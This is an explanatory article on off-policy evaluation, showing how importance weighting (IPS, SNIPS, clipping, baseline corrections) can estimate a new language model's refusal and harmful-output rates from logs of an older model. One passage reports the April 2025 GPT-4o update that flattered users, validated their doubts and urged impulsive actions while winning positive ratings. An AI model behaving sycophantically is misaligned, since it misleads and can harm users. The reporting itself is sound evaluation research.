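# Off-policy evaluation of safety behaviour from logged user feedback

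## What is being estimated, and from which records?

Off-policy evaluation is a group of statistical methods that estimate how one decision-making system would perform, using records that a different system produced. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from the results of their actions. In that field, a *policy* is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy in this sense because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a request and then draws one. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) treat language models this way in *OTROPE*. They want to judge a newer model from human labels on an older model's responses, because tests on live users are often costly and risky.

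Before releasing a new model, a developer concerned with safety wants to know how often it will decline requests and how often it will give harmful help. The developer already has a large log of conversations with the current model, a few of which have a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the user. Off-policy evaluation is an attempt to estimate both rates for the new model from that log.

### The parts of a record

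A record has up to four parts. The *request* is the user's message and the conversation before it. The *response* is the text the model returned. The *propensity* is the model's probability of giving that response to that request. The *user rating*, which most records lack, is a reaction the user chose to leave. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) describes the logs of search engines, advertising systems and recommenders in the same way, as an input, an output, the output's probability and some feedback, such as a click.

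Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, a question the old model refuses three times in ten. This time it answers, and the user leaves a thumbs-up. If we count all answers as one response, the record contains the question, the answer, a propensity of 0.7 and the thumbs-up. It doesn't include how the user would have reacted to a refusal, and no later analysis can recover that reaction.

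Data of this kind are called *bandit feedback*, after the slot machine, whose player learns only what the chosen lever pays. Swaminathan and Joachims note that the log is biased, because it over-represents responses the old model favoured, and incomplete, because it has no feedback on responses the model did not give. A plain average of the ratings therefore estimates how well the old model did. To estimate the new model's performance, an analyst has to weight some records more heavily than others, and needs the propensity to calculate the weights.

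The propensity is also the part most likely to be missing. Xiang and colleagues note that people who use a model through an API often cannot obtain the probabilities of its responses. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) treats the old policy as unknown and possibly a mixture of several model configurations. Some analysts estimate the missing probabilities afterwards, as *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) does for a health coach whose recorded choices were only which tool and which style to use. Even with so few options, the estimates were imperfect. Their expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency) was 0.050 for style and 0.157 for tools. A developer that runs its own model can avoid the problem by storing the probability when the model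 responds.

### The old model and the new one

The *logging policy*, or old model, is the model and settings that produced the recorded responses. The *target policy*, or new model, is the model and settings whose behaviour the developer wants to estimate. Both definitions include the settings because what a user receives depends on the developer's standing instructions to the model, the randomness of its sampling and any filters around it, as well as on the model's weights.

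An apparent refusal may come from a filter rather than the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a classifier that stops a request before or during generation, a refusal that the model writes, and a filter that acts on the finished text. A benchmark may report all three as one refusal rate. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests to Claude Opus 5 and the model wrote a refusal to a further 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the apparent refusals came from the classifier. If a developer replaces both the model and the classifier, the target policy includes both changes, and an estimate based only on the model's text will miss the change in classifier.

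### Refusal rate and harmful-output rate

The *refusal rate* is the share of requests that a model declines to fulfil. The *harmful-output rate* is the share of all requests that a model answers with content judged harmful under a stated rule. Both have the same mathematical form. Write *x* for a request, *y* for a response and π(*y* | *x*) for the probability that policy π gives *y* in reply to *x*. Let *g*(*x*, *y*) equal 1 if the response has the property in question and 0 if it does not. The rate is then

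V(π) = Σ P(*x*) · π(*y* | *x*) · *g*(*x*, *y*),

where the sum runs over all requests and responses, and P(*x*) is the share of traffic that request *x* makes up. Moving from the old model to the new one changes π and leaves P and *g* alone. That is an assumption about people as well as about models, because users may start to ask for different things once a more capable system arrives.

Safety benchmarks usually report a different pair of numbers. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) defines an over-refusal rate, the probability of refusal given a harmless prompt, and a harmful-compliance rate, the probability of unsafe content given a toxic one. Across 21 open-weight models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). Airavata, for example, refused 40.70% of harmless prompts on the OR-Bench benchmark but still produced unsafe content for 11.70% of toxic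 ones. A developer therefore cannot infer a model's harmful-compliance rate from its over-refusal rate and has to estimate the two separately.

Developers can use these conditional rates to compare models, but to estimate how many harmful answers will go out in a month, they also need to know how common dangerous requests are. A model that complies with 2% of dangerous requests produces 20 harmful answers per million requests if one request in a thousand is dangerous, and 20,000 per million if every request is. Benchmark makers choose their own mix of requests, whereas a log contains the mix that users sent.

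### Properties of the text and reactions of users

Whether a response is a refusal, or contains instructions that a given rule forbids, is a property of its text. Anyone with the request, the response and the rule can label such a property, on the day of the conversation or two years later. The labeller may be a person or a *judge*, a language model or classifier that labels in a person's place. The same labeller can label text from both models in the same way. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applying one fixed set of automated graders to a candidate model's responses before release and to real traffic afterwards.

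Users can react only to responses they saw, and their reactions depend on the text, who they are and what they wanted. A judge can try to predict whether a user would have pressed thumbs-down on an answer that nobody received, but there is no recorded reaction to that answer.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, make a closely related distinction between generating an output and scoring it. It is easy to generate a new output offline by running another model on a stored request, but harder to score it when scores come from people. In their setting, users choose their own model, so a user who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate that model generously. Generating new text with a different model does not remove this bias from the scores.

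This distinction affects the choice of method. A developer who wants to know a new model's refusal rate, and can run the model, can run it on old requests and label its answers. This procedure, known as replay, needs no ratings. If the developer wants to know how satisfied users will be, replay provides the new responses but not users' reactions to them, so the developer must either reweight the logged reactions or predict the missing ones. Developers also use ratings in place of safety labels when a log is too large for anyone to read, hoping that a thumbs-down will mark the harmful responses.

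Text labels also contain errors. Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judges from different model families and found that they agreed closely on over-refusal but varied substantially on harmful compliance. People and machines can mostly recognise a refusal, but whether an output counts as harmful depends far more on the rule and on who applies it. The definition of the harmful-output rate therefore has to include a stated rule.

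### Why estimate before release

Developers usually learn how users react to a new system by running an A/B test, in which they give the new version to some users at random and compare those users' outcomes with everyone else's. The comparison is sound because real people receive the new model's responses, but this also means that the test can expose them to harmful answers. Jin and Syrgkanis add that randomising the choice of model disrupts users' experience, so these experiments stay small in practice. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's plain-language account of its replay method, gives the method's aim as previewing a new model's behaviour without exposing users to it.

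A live test can also mislead. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April because the updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that users in a small A/B test, which tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down among other measures, had seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users.

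Off-policy evaluation would presumably not have caught the problem, because an accurate forecast of thumbs-up from old logs would have been favourable, as the live measurement was. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, the property that turned out to matter. Estimating before release avoids exposing users to the new model during measurement, but the developer still has to choose the right quantity to estimate.

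### From surveys to language models

The central idea comes from survey sampling. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) showed how to estimate a population total when some units are more likely to be sampled than others. The statistician divides each sampled value by that unit's probability of selection, so a household with a one-in-a-hundred chance of selection counts as a hundred households, and one with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten. In a conversation log, the old model plays the role of the sampling design, because it randomly drew the recorded response from many possible ones.

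By the early 2010s, researchers were applying this reasoning to the logs of advertising, search and recommendation systems. These systems had an advantage over household surveys because software that makes a random choice can record the exact probability of that choice. In 2015, Swaminathan and Joachims used the weighted records to train new policies as well as to evaluate them.

In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) later asked whether developers could evaluate a new language model with feedback that people had given on another model's responses. Their records were short lists of responses that people had ranked by preference, and they estimated the probability that a model's first response is the one people prefer. Some of their experiments used synthetic problems with only seven possible responses to each query, far fewer than in open-ended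 text. According to Xiang and colleagues, most of the work that followed used similar estimators to build training objectives rather than to evaluate models. The health-coaching work of 2025 and several papers from 2026 returned to evaluation, mostly with ratings, task rewards or human quality scores as the outcome. A safety rate can be estimated with the formula above by changing only *g*.

### A running example

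Suppose a developer has a log of one million requests to its old model, of which 1,000 (0.1%) seek dangerous help and 999,000 are ordinary. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model either refuses or complies, with the same probability for every request of a given type. Only compliance with a dangerous request counts as a harmful output.

| Per million requests | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
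| Ordinary requests refused | 9,990 (1%) | 4,995 (0.5%) |
| Dangerous requests refused | 980 (98%) | 940 (94%) |
| Dangerous requests fulfilled | 20 (2%) | 60 (6%) |
| **Refusal rate** | **1.097%** | **0.5935%** |
| **Harmful-output rate** | **20 per million** | **60 per million** |

The new model is less annoying to ordinary users but three times as likely to help with a dangerous request. Its refusal rate barely reflects this danger. If it refused every dangerous request, the harmful-output rate would fall from 60 per million to zero, but the refusal rate would rise only from 0.5935% to 0.5995%.

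Harm rates of this size are realistic. The example's rates are equivalent to 2 and 6 per 100,000 assistant turns, the unit Williams and colleagues use to report production rates for ChatGPT. Their graders found self-harm content at rates between 3.7 and 5.6 across four successive models. Extremist content rose nearly sixfold, from 0.8 with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4, compared with a threefold rise in the example.

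If an A/B test sent 10,000 requests to each model, the new model would produce 0.6 harmful answers on average and the old model 0.2. To see the difference clearly, the developer would have to run the test until dozens of harmful answers had reached users.

Users rate 1% of conversations, so the log contains 10,000 rated ones. Suppose for now that users rate every kind of conversation equally often, and that a rating shows without error whether the response was a refusal, a harmful output or neither. Both assumptions are generous, but they isolate the problem of using evidence from one model to evaluate another. The developer has also stored every propensity and can compute the probability that the new model would have given each recorded response. It has no user reactions to the new model, so it has to estimate that model's two rates from ratings of the old one.

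## How do importance weights turn old records into an estimate for a new model?

The developer wants an average over the responses the new model would give, but its log holds the responses the old model gave. For most requests the two models choose among the same responses and differ only in how often they choose each one. If the new model would give a recorded response twice as often as the old model did, the record should count double, and if half as often, it should count half. This ratio is the *importance weight*. Writing π₀ for the old model and π for the new one, it is

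w(*x*, *y*) = π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*).

### Inverse propensity scoring

The estimator follows from the formula for a rate in two lines. Multiply and divide every term by π₀(*y* | *x*), then read the result as an average over the old model's records:

V(π) = Σ P(*x*) · π(*y* | *x*) · *g*(*x*, *y*) = Σ P(*x*) · π₀(*y* | *x*) · w(*x*, *y*) · *g*(*x*, *y*)

V(π) = E₀[w · *g*],

where E₀ is the average over requests from users and responses from the old model. A log of *n* records is a sample from exactly that population, so the analyst can replace E₀ with the average over the log:

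IPS = (1/*n*) · Σ wᵢ · *g*ᵢ.

*Inverse propensity scoring* is named for the propensity in the denominator of each weight, where Horvitz and Thompson put a household's chance of selection.

Each product wᵢ · *g*ᵢ has an expected value of V(π), so their average does too. IPS is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that its estimates from many logs of the same size would average out to the new model's true rate. This holds for logs of any size, but any one estimate can still be far from the true rate.

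The derivation assumes that the logged propensities are correct. If the old model gave a harmful answer with probability 0.02 and the log records 0.01, the weight is twice what it should be. If the log halves the probability of every harmful answer, the estimated harmful-output rate doubles too.

IPS also needs *support*, meaning that the old model could have given every response the new model might give. Suppose the old model in the running example had refused every dangerous request. The new model's 60 harmful answers per million would have no counterpart in the log, and IPS would estimate a rate of zero however many records the developer collected. Swaminathan and Joachims make the same point about learning, noting that if the logging policy leaves some outputs unexplored, one can easily construct cases in which learning fails even with unlimited data. The problem would be hard to detect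 from the weights, because their average should be 1 and would fall short by only 0.00006, about the size of its chance variation in a log of a million records.

Finally, the outcome must depend only on the request and the response. A refusal label meets this condition if the same labelling rule is applied to both models' text. A user rating meets it only if users would rate the same text the same way whichever model wrote it. A user who has just read an announcement about the new model might rate its text differently.

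### Why large weights make the estimate unstable

For independent records, the variance of the estimate is

Var(IPS) = (E₀[w² · *g*²] − V(π)²) / *n*.

A safety label is 0 or 1, so the first term is at most E₀[w²], the mean squared weight. The weights average 1 whatever the two models are, but the average of their squares has no fixed upper bound. Suppose the new model gives a certain response half the time and the old model gave it once in a hundred, so its weight is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. That response contributes 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 to the mean weight, but 0.01 × 2,500 = 25 to the mean squared weight.

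A log of 100 such requests contains this response once on average. If it appears exactly once, IPS correctly estimates its share at 50%. But 37% of such logs don't contain it, which gives an estimate of zero, and 26% contain it at least twice, which gives an estimate of 100% or more.

Swaminathan and Joachims note that the variance has no upper bound, because a propensity close to zero can move the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. Owen (2018) writes in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy when done well, but can also give infinite variance. It works well when the old model produced the outcome of interest more often than the new one would. Averaging w² · *g* over the old model's responses gives the same number as averaging w · *g* over the new model's, so the variance depends on the size of the weights on the responses that count towards the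 rate.

### The running example

The running example shows both cases. In a log of a million requests, the developer would expect these records:

| Kind of record | Expected number | Importance weight | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request refused | 9,990 | 0.5 | 4,995 |
| Ordinary request fulfilled | 989,010 | 1.005 | 994,005 |
| Dangerous request refused | 980 | 0.959 | 940 |
| Dangerous request fulfilled | 20 | 3 | 60 |

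The last column reproduces the new model's behaviour exactly, because it uses expected numbers. A real log varies around them.

The 10,000 rated records contain about 100 refusals of ordinary requests and 10 of dangerous ones. IPS estimates the new model's refusal rate at 0.59%, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. If users had rated 10,000 responses from the new model, the standard deviation would have been 0.08 points. The old log gives a more precise estimate here because the old model refused ordinary requests twice as often as the new one, so the developer has more of these refusals to count, each at half weight.

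To estimate the harmful-output rate, suppose that reviewers label all million records without error. The log contains about 20 harmful answers, each with a weight of 3, so the estimate is 60 per million. Its standard deviation is 13 per million, compared with 8 per million for an estimate from a million responses by the new model. The log is less precise here because the old model rarely gave harmful answers. With only the 10,000 rated records, the standard deviation would be 134 per million, more than twice the rate.

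These weights are mild because each model has only two options. Long written answers can produce far more extreme ones.

### Dividing by the total weight

IPS can also give impossible estimates. In one example, five records are labelled by whether the response was a refusal. In the fifth, the old model refused with probability 0.2, and the new model would refuse with probability 0.8.

| Record | Weight | Refusal | Weight × label |
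|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **7** | **3** | **5.5** |

The old model refused three times out of five, or 60%. The IPS estimate for the new model is 5.5 / 5 = 1.1, a refusal rate of 110%.

The total weight shows what went wrong. Given support, the mean weight has an expected value of exactly 1:

E₀[w] = Σ P(*x*) · π₀(*y* | *x*) · π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*x*) · π(*y* | *x*) = 1.

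Five records should therefore carry a total weight of about 5, and these carry 7. By chance, the sample has too many responses that the new model favours. *Self-normalised importance sampling* (SNIPS) corrects for the excess by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of records:

SNIPS = Σ wᵢ · *g*ᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The estimate becomes 5.5 / 7 = 0.786. SNIPS is a weighted average of the observed labels, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

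Survey statisticians call this ratio the Hájek estimator. Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, describe the mean weight as a *control variate*, a random quantity whose true average is known. If the mean weight is too high in a sample, the unnormalized estimate is probably too high too, and dividing it by the mean weight cancels part of the shared error. Recommender systems still use the method, for example in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025).

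SNIPS also gives consistent rates when an analyst recodes the labels. Suppose a second analyst counts fulfilled requests instead of refusals in the same five records. IPS estimates that 1.5 / 5 = 30% of requests are fulfilled, which adds up to 140% with its 110% estimate for refusals. SNIPS estimates 21.4% fulfilled and 78.6% refused, which add up to 100%. In general, adding a constant to every label shifts the SNIPS estimate by that constant, but shifts the IPS estimate by the constant times the mean weight.

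The choice of label also affects precision. With 10,000 rated records in the running example, IPS has a standard deviation of 0.058 points if the developer counts refusals and 0.105 points if it counts fulfilled requests, although either rate determines the other. SNIPS has a standard deviation of 0.058 points in both cases.

### The bias and precision of SNIPS

The price of normalising is a bias, because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. A log with one record makes the bias easy to see. The weight cancels, leaving the label itself, so SNIPS would on average return the old model's rate with no correction at all. As the log grows, the estimate moves from the old model's rate towards the new model's. To a first approximation, the remaining bias is

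Bias(SNIPS) ≈ −E₀[w² · (*g* − V(π))] / *n*.

The bias is of order 1/*n*, so doubling the number of records roughly halves it, while the standard deviation falls only by a factor of about 1.4. In large logs the bias is negligible. For the refusal rate in the running example, it is less than 0.00003 percentage points. It matters more with few records and large weights, particularly in safety work, because if the new model is more harmful than the old one, a pull towards the old rate makes the new model look safer than it is.

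Swaminathan and Joachims prove that SNIPS is *strongly consistent*, meaning that it converges to the true rate with probability 1 as the log grows. This holds because, when the records are independent and there is full support, the numerator divided by *n* converges to V(π) and the denominator divided by *n* converges to 1.

To find the variance of SNIPS, statisticians use the *delta method*, which replaces a curved function with a straight line near its expected value. Close to the truth, the error of SNIPS is roughly the average of wᵢ · (*g*ᵢ − V(π)), so

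Var(SNIPS) ≈ E₀[w² · (*g* − V(π))²] / *n*.

An analyst can estimate the variance of SNIPS from the log as Σ wᵢ²(*g*ᵢ − SNIPS)² / (Σ wᵢ)². This formula uses each label's distance from the estimated rate, whereas the IPS formula uses the label itself. If every response were a refusal, SNIPS would always return 1, while IPS would still vary with the weights. When an outcome is rare, as most kinds of harmful output are, V(π) is close to zero, so the two formulas give nearly the same variance and normalising barely reduces it.

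The delta method gives a standard deviation of 0.18 for the five records, which is too small. The fifth record has more than half the total weight, so it pulls the estimate close to its own label, and the small gap between them makes the estimate look more precise than it is. If the old model had fulfilled that request instead, the record's weight would have been 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and SNIPS would have given 0.46 instead of 0.786. Approximations like this need many records, none of which dominates the total weight.

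The accuracy of IPS also depends on how noisy the labels are. *A comparative study of counterfactual estimators* (Nedelec, Le Roux and Perchet, 2017) separates two sources of variance: randomness in the outcome of a given response, and chance in which responses enter the log. It shows that IPS is close to optimal when outcomes are very noisy, but inefficient when the same response nearly always has the same outcome, because IPS ignores which responses the sample happened to contain. Safety labels are mostly of the second kind, since a text labelled a refusal once will usually be labelled a refusal again. In the paper's experiment with 20 possible actions and nearly fixed outcomes, the most accurate method was to average the outcomes of each action separately and weight those averages by the new policy's probabilities. That method needs every action to appear in the log, which is feasible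 for 20 actions but not for free text.

### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* (ESS) summarises how unequal the weights are:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The ESS equals the number of records when all weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one weight is far larger than the rest. For the five records it is 49 / 18.5 = 2.65. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021) explain in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* that if the ESS is n, the SNIPS estimate is about as good as one from n responses drawn from the new policy.

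The effective sample size formula is only approximate. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2022) traces part of its derivation to a 1992 technical report by the statistician Augustine Kong and attributes its popularity to its simplicity as a rule of thumb. The formula does not use the labels, so it gives the same effective sample size for every rate an analyst might estimate from a given log.

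The effective sample size (ESS) can mislead badly when the outcome is rare. The million-record log in the running example has an ESS of about 997,000, which suggests that it is almost as good as a million responses from the new model. For estimating the harmful-output rate, it is worth only about 333,000 responses, because the records of harmful outputs have weights of 3. Those records barely lower the ESS because the other nearly one million have weights close to 1. An estimate for a rare harm can therefore be imprecise even when the ESS is high, though a low ESS is still a good reason to distrust an estimate.

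### Clipping

Another way to reduce variance is to cap the weights. The analyst chooses a limit *M* and replaces every larger weight with *M*:

Clipped IPS = (1/*n*) · Σ min(*M*, wᵢ) · *g*ᵢ.

With a cap of 2, the estimate for the five records falls from 1.1 to 0.7. Swaminathan and Joachims note that a smaller cap *M* reduces the variance but increases the bias. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting *M* near the ratio of the largest recorded propensity to the smallest.

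For labels of 0 and 1, clipping can only lower the expected estimate. It most reduces the contribution of responses that the new model gives much more often than the old one did, which are the ones a developer looking for new harms most needs to see. In the running example, a cap of 2 leaves the estimated refusal rate unchanged because no refusal has a weight above 1, but it lowers the expected estimate of the harmful-output rate from 60 per million to 40. The standard deviation falls from 13 to 9, but the bias of 20 outweighs this gain. With a cap of 1, the estimate would average 20 per million, which is the old model's rate, so it would not show the threefold rise.

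Clipping makes more sense when a few weights in the hundreds would otherwise largely determine the estimate. Even then, it biases the estimated harmful-output rate downward, so a developer who reports a clipped rate should also report the cap.

### Propensity overfitting

Developers usually evaluate several candidates. They may compare hundreds of combinations of model, instructions and settings, and keep the one with the lowest estimated harmful-output rate. A candidate can get a low IPS estimate by avoiding the recorded harmful answers, or by giving low probability to all the recorded responses, including the harmless ones, perhaps because it words everything differently. In the second case, its weights and estimated rate are close to zero regardless of how often its own answers would be harmful.

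Swaminathan and Joachims call this *propensity overfitting*. In their example, a system sees a whole number between 1 and *k* and has to return a number from the same range. The loss is −2 if the two match and −1 if they don't, so no policy can have a true average below −2. The logging policy picked at random, with a propensity of 1/*k*. Another policy copies the log, returning the recorded number for each input. If no input occurs twice, every record has a weight of *k*, and the copying policy's estimated loss is −*k* or lower. For *k* = 100, this useless policy has an estimated loss of −100 or lower, at least fifty times the best possible true average of −2.

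Recoding the losses doesn't help. If the analyst adds 2 to every loss, making it 0 for a match and 1 for a miss, a policy that avoids every recorded output gets an estimated loss of 0, the same as a perfect policy.

Both failures show up in the mean weight, which should be close to 1. Swaminathan and Joachims trained policies on four labelling tasks, scoring them with either clipped IPS or SNIPS and penalising variance in both cases. On the TMC dataset, which has 22 labels per item, training with clipped IPS and positive losses produced a policy with a mean weight of 0.000. It got 17.3 labels wrong per item, worse than random guessing and far worse than the logging policy's 3.4. When they shifted the losses to be negative, the mean weight was 2.8 and the policy got 2.2 labels wrong. With SNIPS, the mean weight was about 0.94 and the policy got about 2.1 labels wrong, whether the losses were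 positive or negative.

That result depended on the variance penalty. Without it, SNIPS had an error of 3.6 on TMC, slightly worse than the logging policy's. When a candidate would rarely choose the logged actions, the few records that match it get nearly all the weight, and the SNIPS estimate is close to the average of those records, which may not be typical. Kuzborskij and colleagues warn that picking the candidate with the best raw estimate can lead to dramatic losses, so they choose by a lower confidence bound on performance.

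### Subtracting a baseline

SNIPS uses the mean weight by dividing by it. An *additive control variate* uses the same information by adding a correction. The analyst chooses a number β, called the baseline, and calculates

β-IPS = β + (1/*n*) · Σ wᵢ · (*g*ᵢ − β) = IPS + β · (1 − mean weight).

Because the mean weight has an expected value of 1, the correction averages zero and the estimate is unbiased for any β fixed in advance. A good choice of β reduces the variance. Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, derived the best value, which can also be written as

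β* = Cov(w, w · *g*) / Var(w).

The baseline is the slope of the line that best predicts a record's weighted outcome from its weight. For the five records, the formula gives a baseline of 1.02 and an estimate of 1.1 + 1.02 × (1 − 1.4) = 0.69.

Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that in large logs the best baseline does at least as well as SNIPS. They first show that SNIPS behaves like β-IPS with the baseline set to V(π), the very rate it is estimating. The two differ by a product of two small errors, which disappears faster than either error alone. Since β* is by definition the best baseline, it can't do worse than V(π). In symbols, where MSE is the mean squared error, or squared bias plus variance,

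MSE(β*-IPS) ≤ MSE(SNIPS) + O(1/*n*²).

The proof assumes independent records, bounded outcomes, bounded weights and a mean weight with an expected value of 1. If β* differs from V(π) and the weights vary, the additive method is strictly better once the log is large enough. The required size depends on the problem, and Jeunen and Gupta still describe SNIPS as a stable and convenient default for very small samples.

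The analyst has to estimate β* from the log, and using the same records to estimate both the baseline and the rate brings back a bias of order 1/*n*, like that of SNIPS. To avoid this, Jeunen and Gupta suggest *cross-fitting*. The analyst divides the log into parts, estimates the baseline on one part and the rate on the others, then repeats this with each part in turn and averages the results. Unlike the SNIPS estimate, the additive estimate can also fall below 0 or above 1.

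The 2026 paper contains no new experiments and relies on earlier ones. Gupta and colleagues simulated recommendation logs of between 100 and 1,000,000 records, with logging policies ranging from very poor to very good, and measured the error over 100 samples for each setting. β*-IPS had the lowest error throughout. Its error was close to that of SNIPS when the logging policy was moderate and clearly lower when the policy strongly favoured the best or the worst items.

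The test on real data is less decisive. On logs from the shopping site ZOZOTOWN, the average relative error was 12.8% for IPS, 11.1% for SNIPS and 10.8% for β*-IPS, the additive method. The last two figures had standard deviations of nearly 4 percentage points, so the 0.3-point difference between them is weak evidence that β*-IPS is more accurate. The case for β*-IPS rests mainly on the proof and the simulations.

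The running example shows how much the gain depends on the outcome. These are the standard deviations for the new model's two rates, with fresh responses from the new model for comparison:

| Method | Refusal rate, 10,000 rated records | Harmful-output rate, 1,000,000 labelled records |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.058 points | 13.4 per million |
| SNIPS | 0.058 points | 13.4 per million |
| β*-IPS | 0.030 points | 13.2 per million |
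| Same number of fresh responses | 0.077 points | 7.7 per million |

For refusals, the best baseline is −0.97 and cuts the standard deviation by almost half. Refusals of ordinary requests have low weights, so a mean weight above 1 indicates that the log contains too few of them and the estimate should go up. SNIPS instead divides the estimate by the mean weight, which lowers it slightly. The gain is this large partly because the example has only two possible responses and the weight nearly determines the label, which is not the case for real text.

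Choosing between IPS and SNIPS makes little difference for harmful outputs, because the estimate depends on about 20 records in a million. About one log in 25 would contain 12 or fewer. With 12, both methods would report roughly 36 harmful answers per million instead of 60. Normalising adjusts only for the mean weight, which would change by less than 0.00003, so it would not correct for the missing harmful answers.

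## What happens to the weights when the response is a long text?

In the running example, each model either refused or complied, so no weight exceeded 3. A real response is a sequence of *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. The model gives each token a probability that depends on the request and the tokens before it. The probability of the whole response is the product of these, so the importance weight is a product too:

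w(*x*, *y*) = r₁ · r₂ · r₃ · …,

where each r is the new model's probability of one token divided by the old model's.

Suppose the new model gives every token of a recorded response a probability 2% higher than the old model did. The weight is then 1.2 for a ten-token response and 380 for a 300-token one. If every probability is 2% lower, the weight for 300 tokens is 0.002. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this *curse of the horizon* lets a few records dominate an estimate even when the two models differ only slightly on each token.

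### A small divergence, multiplied by length

The usual measure of how much two models differ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average logarithm of the weight over the responses the new model would write. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The logarithm turns the product of ratios into a sum, so the divergence grows with length. Two models that differ by 0.01 nats per token differ by 3 nats over 300 tokens.

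A sum of many small terms is often roughly normal, so suppose that the log weights are. The weights must still average 1 over the old model's responses, which forces the mean log weight there to be minus half the variance. Over the new model's responses, the mean is plus half the variance, and this is the divergence. A divergence of 3 nats therefore means a variance of 6. The mean squared weight is e⁶, or about 403, and

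ESS ≈ *n* / E₀[w²] = 10,000 · e⁻⁶ ≈ 25.

A log of 10,000 records has an effective sample size of about 25. The median weight is 0.05, and about 72 records account for half the total weight.

Real weights can be worse than the normal formula predicts. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained small language models on responses from outdated copies of themselves. For one of these models, Qwen3-1.7B, the ESS of the single-token ratios fell below half the batch when the mean log ratio was −0.15 nats, where the formula predicts 74%. Huang and colleagues used whole-response weights to train a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, on answers it had written to competition mathematics problems up to ten updates earlier. The ESS collapsed, and the model's accuracy then fell sharply. Two product releases presumably differ by much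 more than ten updates.

The weights on long responses add the most error to the estimate of the harmful-output rate. In the running example, the million-record log contains about 20 harmful answers, each with a weight of 3. If the models also word these answers differently, with a divergence of 3 nats, each weight becomes 3 times a random factor that averages 1, and the standard deviation of the IPS estimate rises from 13 to about 270 per million. In 87% of such logs, none of the harmful answers has a factor above 20, and the estimates from those logs average 30 per million, half the true rate. IPS is still unbiased because occasional huge overestimates offset the underestimates, but a developer with one log will probably see a figure that is too low.

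### How many records a divergence requires

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of records needed grows like e^D, where D is the divergence. If s is the typical distance of log w from D over the new model's responses, about e^(D + s) records are enough for an accurate estimate and about e^(D − s) are too few, up to a constant factor multiplying s. The threshold is therefore sharp on a logarithmic scale when s is small compared with D.

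For a label of 0 or 1 and a log of *n* = e^(D + t) records, their upper bound on the average error of IPS is

√V(π) · (e^(−t/4) + 2 · √P(log w > D + t/2)),

where P is a probability over the new model's responses. Both terms shrink as t grows. If the log has only e^(D − t) records, the mean weight usually falls well short of 1. More exactly, the probability that it reaches 1 − δ is at most

e^(−t/2) + P(log w ≤ D − t/2) / (1 − δ).

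With 3,000-token responses and the same 0.01 nats per token, D is 30. The second bound then gives at most an 18% chance that the mean weight of 10,000 records reaches even 0.5.

| Response length | Divergence | ESS of 10,000 records | e^D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens | 0.3 nats | 5,488 | 1.3 |
| 100 tokens | 1 nat | 1,353 | 2.7 |
| 300 tokens | 3 nats | 25 | 20 |
| 1,000 tokens | 10 nats | below 1 | 22,000 |
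| 3,000 tokens | 30 nats | below 1 | 10 trillion |

The ESS column uses the normal approximation. An ESS calculated from actual weights can't fall below 1, so a log of long responses can look better than it is because it lacks the responses that would have had the largest weights.

The last two columns measure different things. ESS depends on the mean squared weight, which a tiny share of enormous weights can dominate. Chatterjee and Diaconis note that a sample size based on the variance is often much larger than good performance requires. At 3 nats, 10,000 records are well above the threshold of 20, so a typical estimate of a common outcome can be better than an ESS of 25 suggests. At 30 nats, the estimate is unusable by both measures.

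Normalising the weights does not change how large the log must be, since the theorem for SNIPS has the same exponential. Chatterjee and Diaconis construct an outcome for which SNIPS almost always estimates the rate as 100% when the log is too small, even if the new model rarely produces that outcome.

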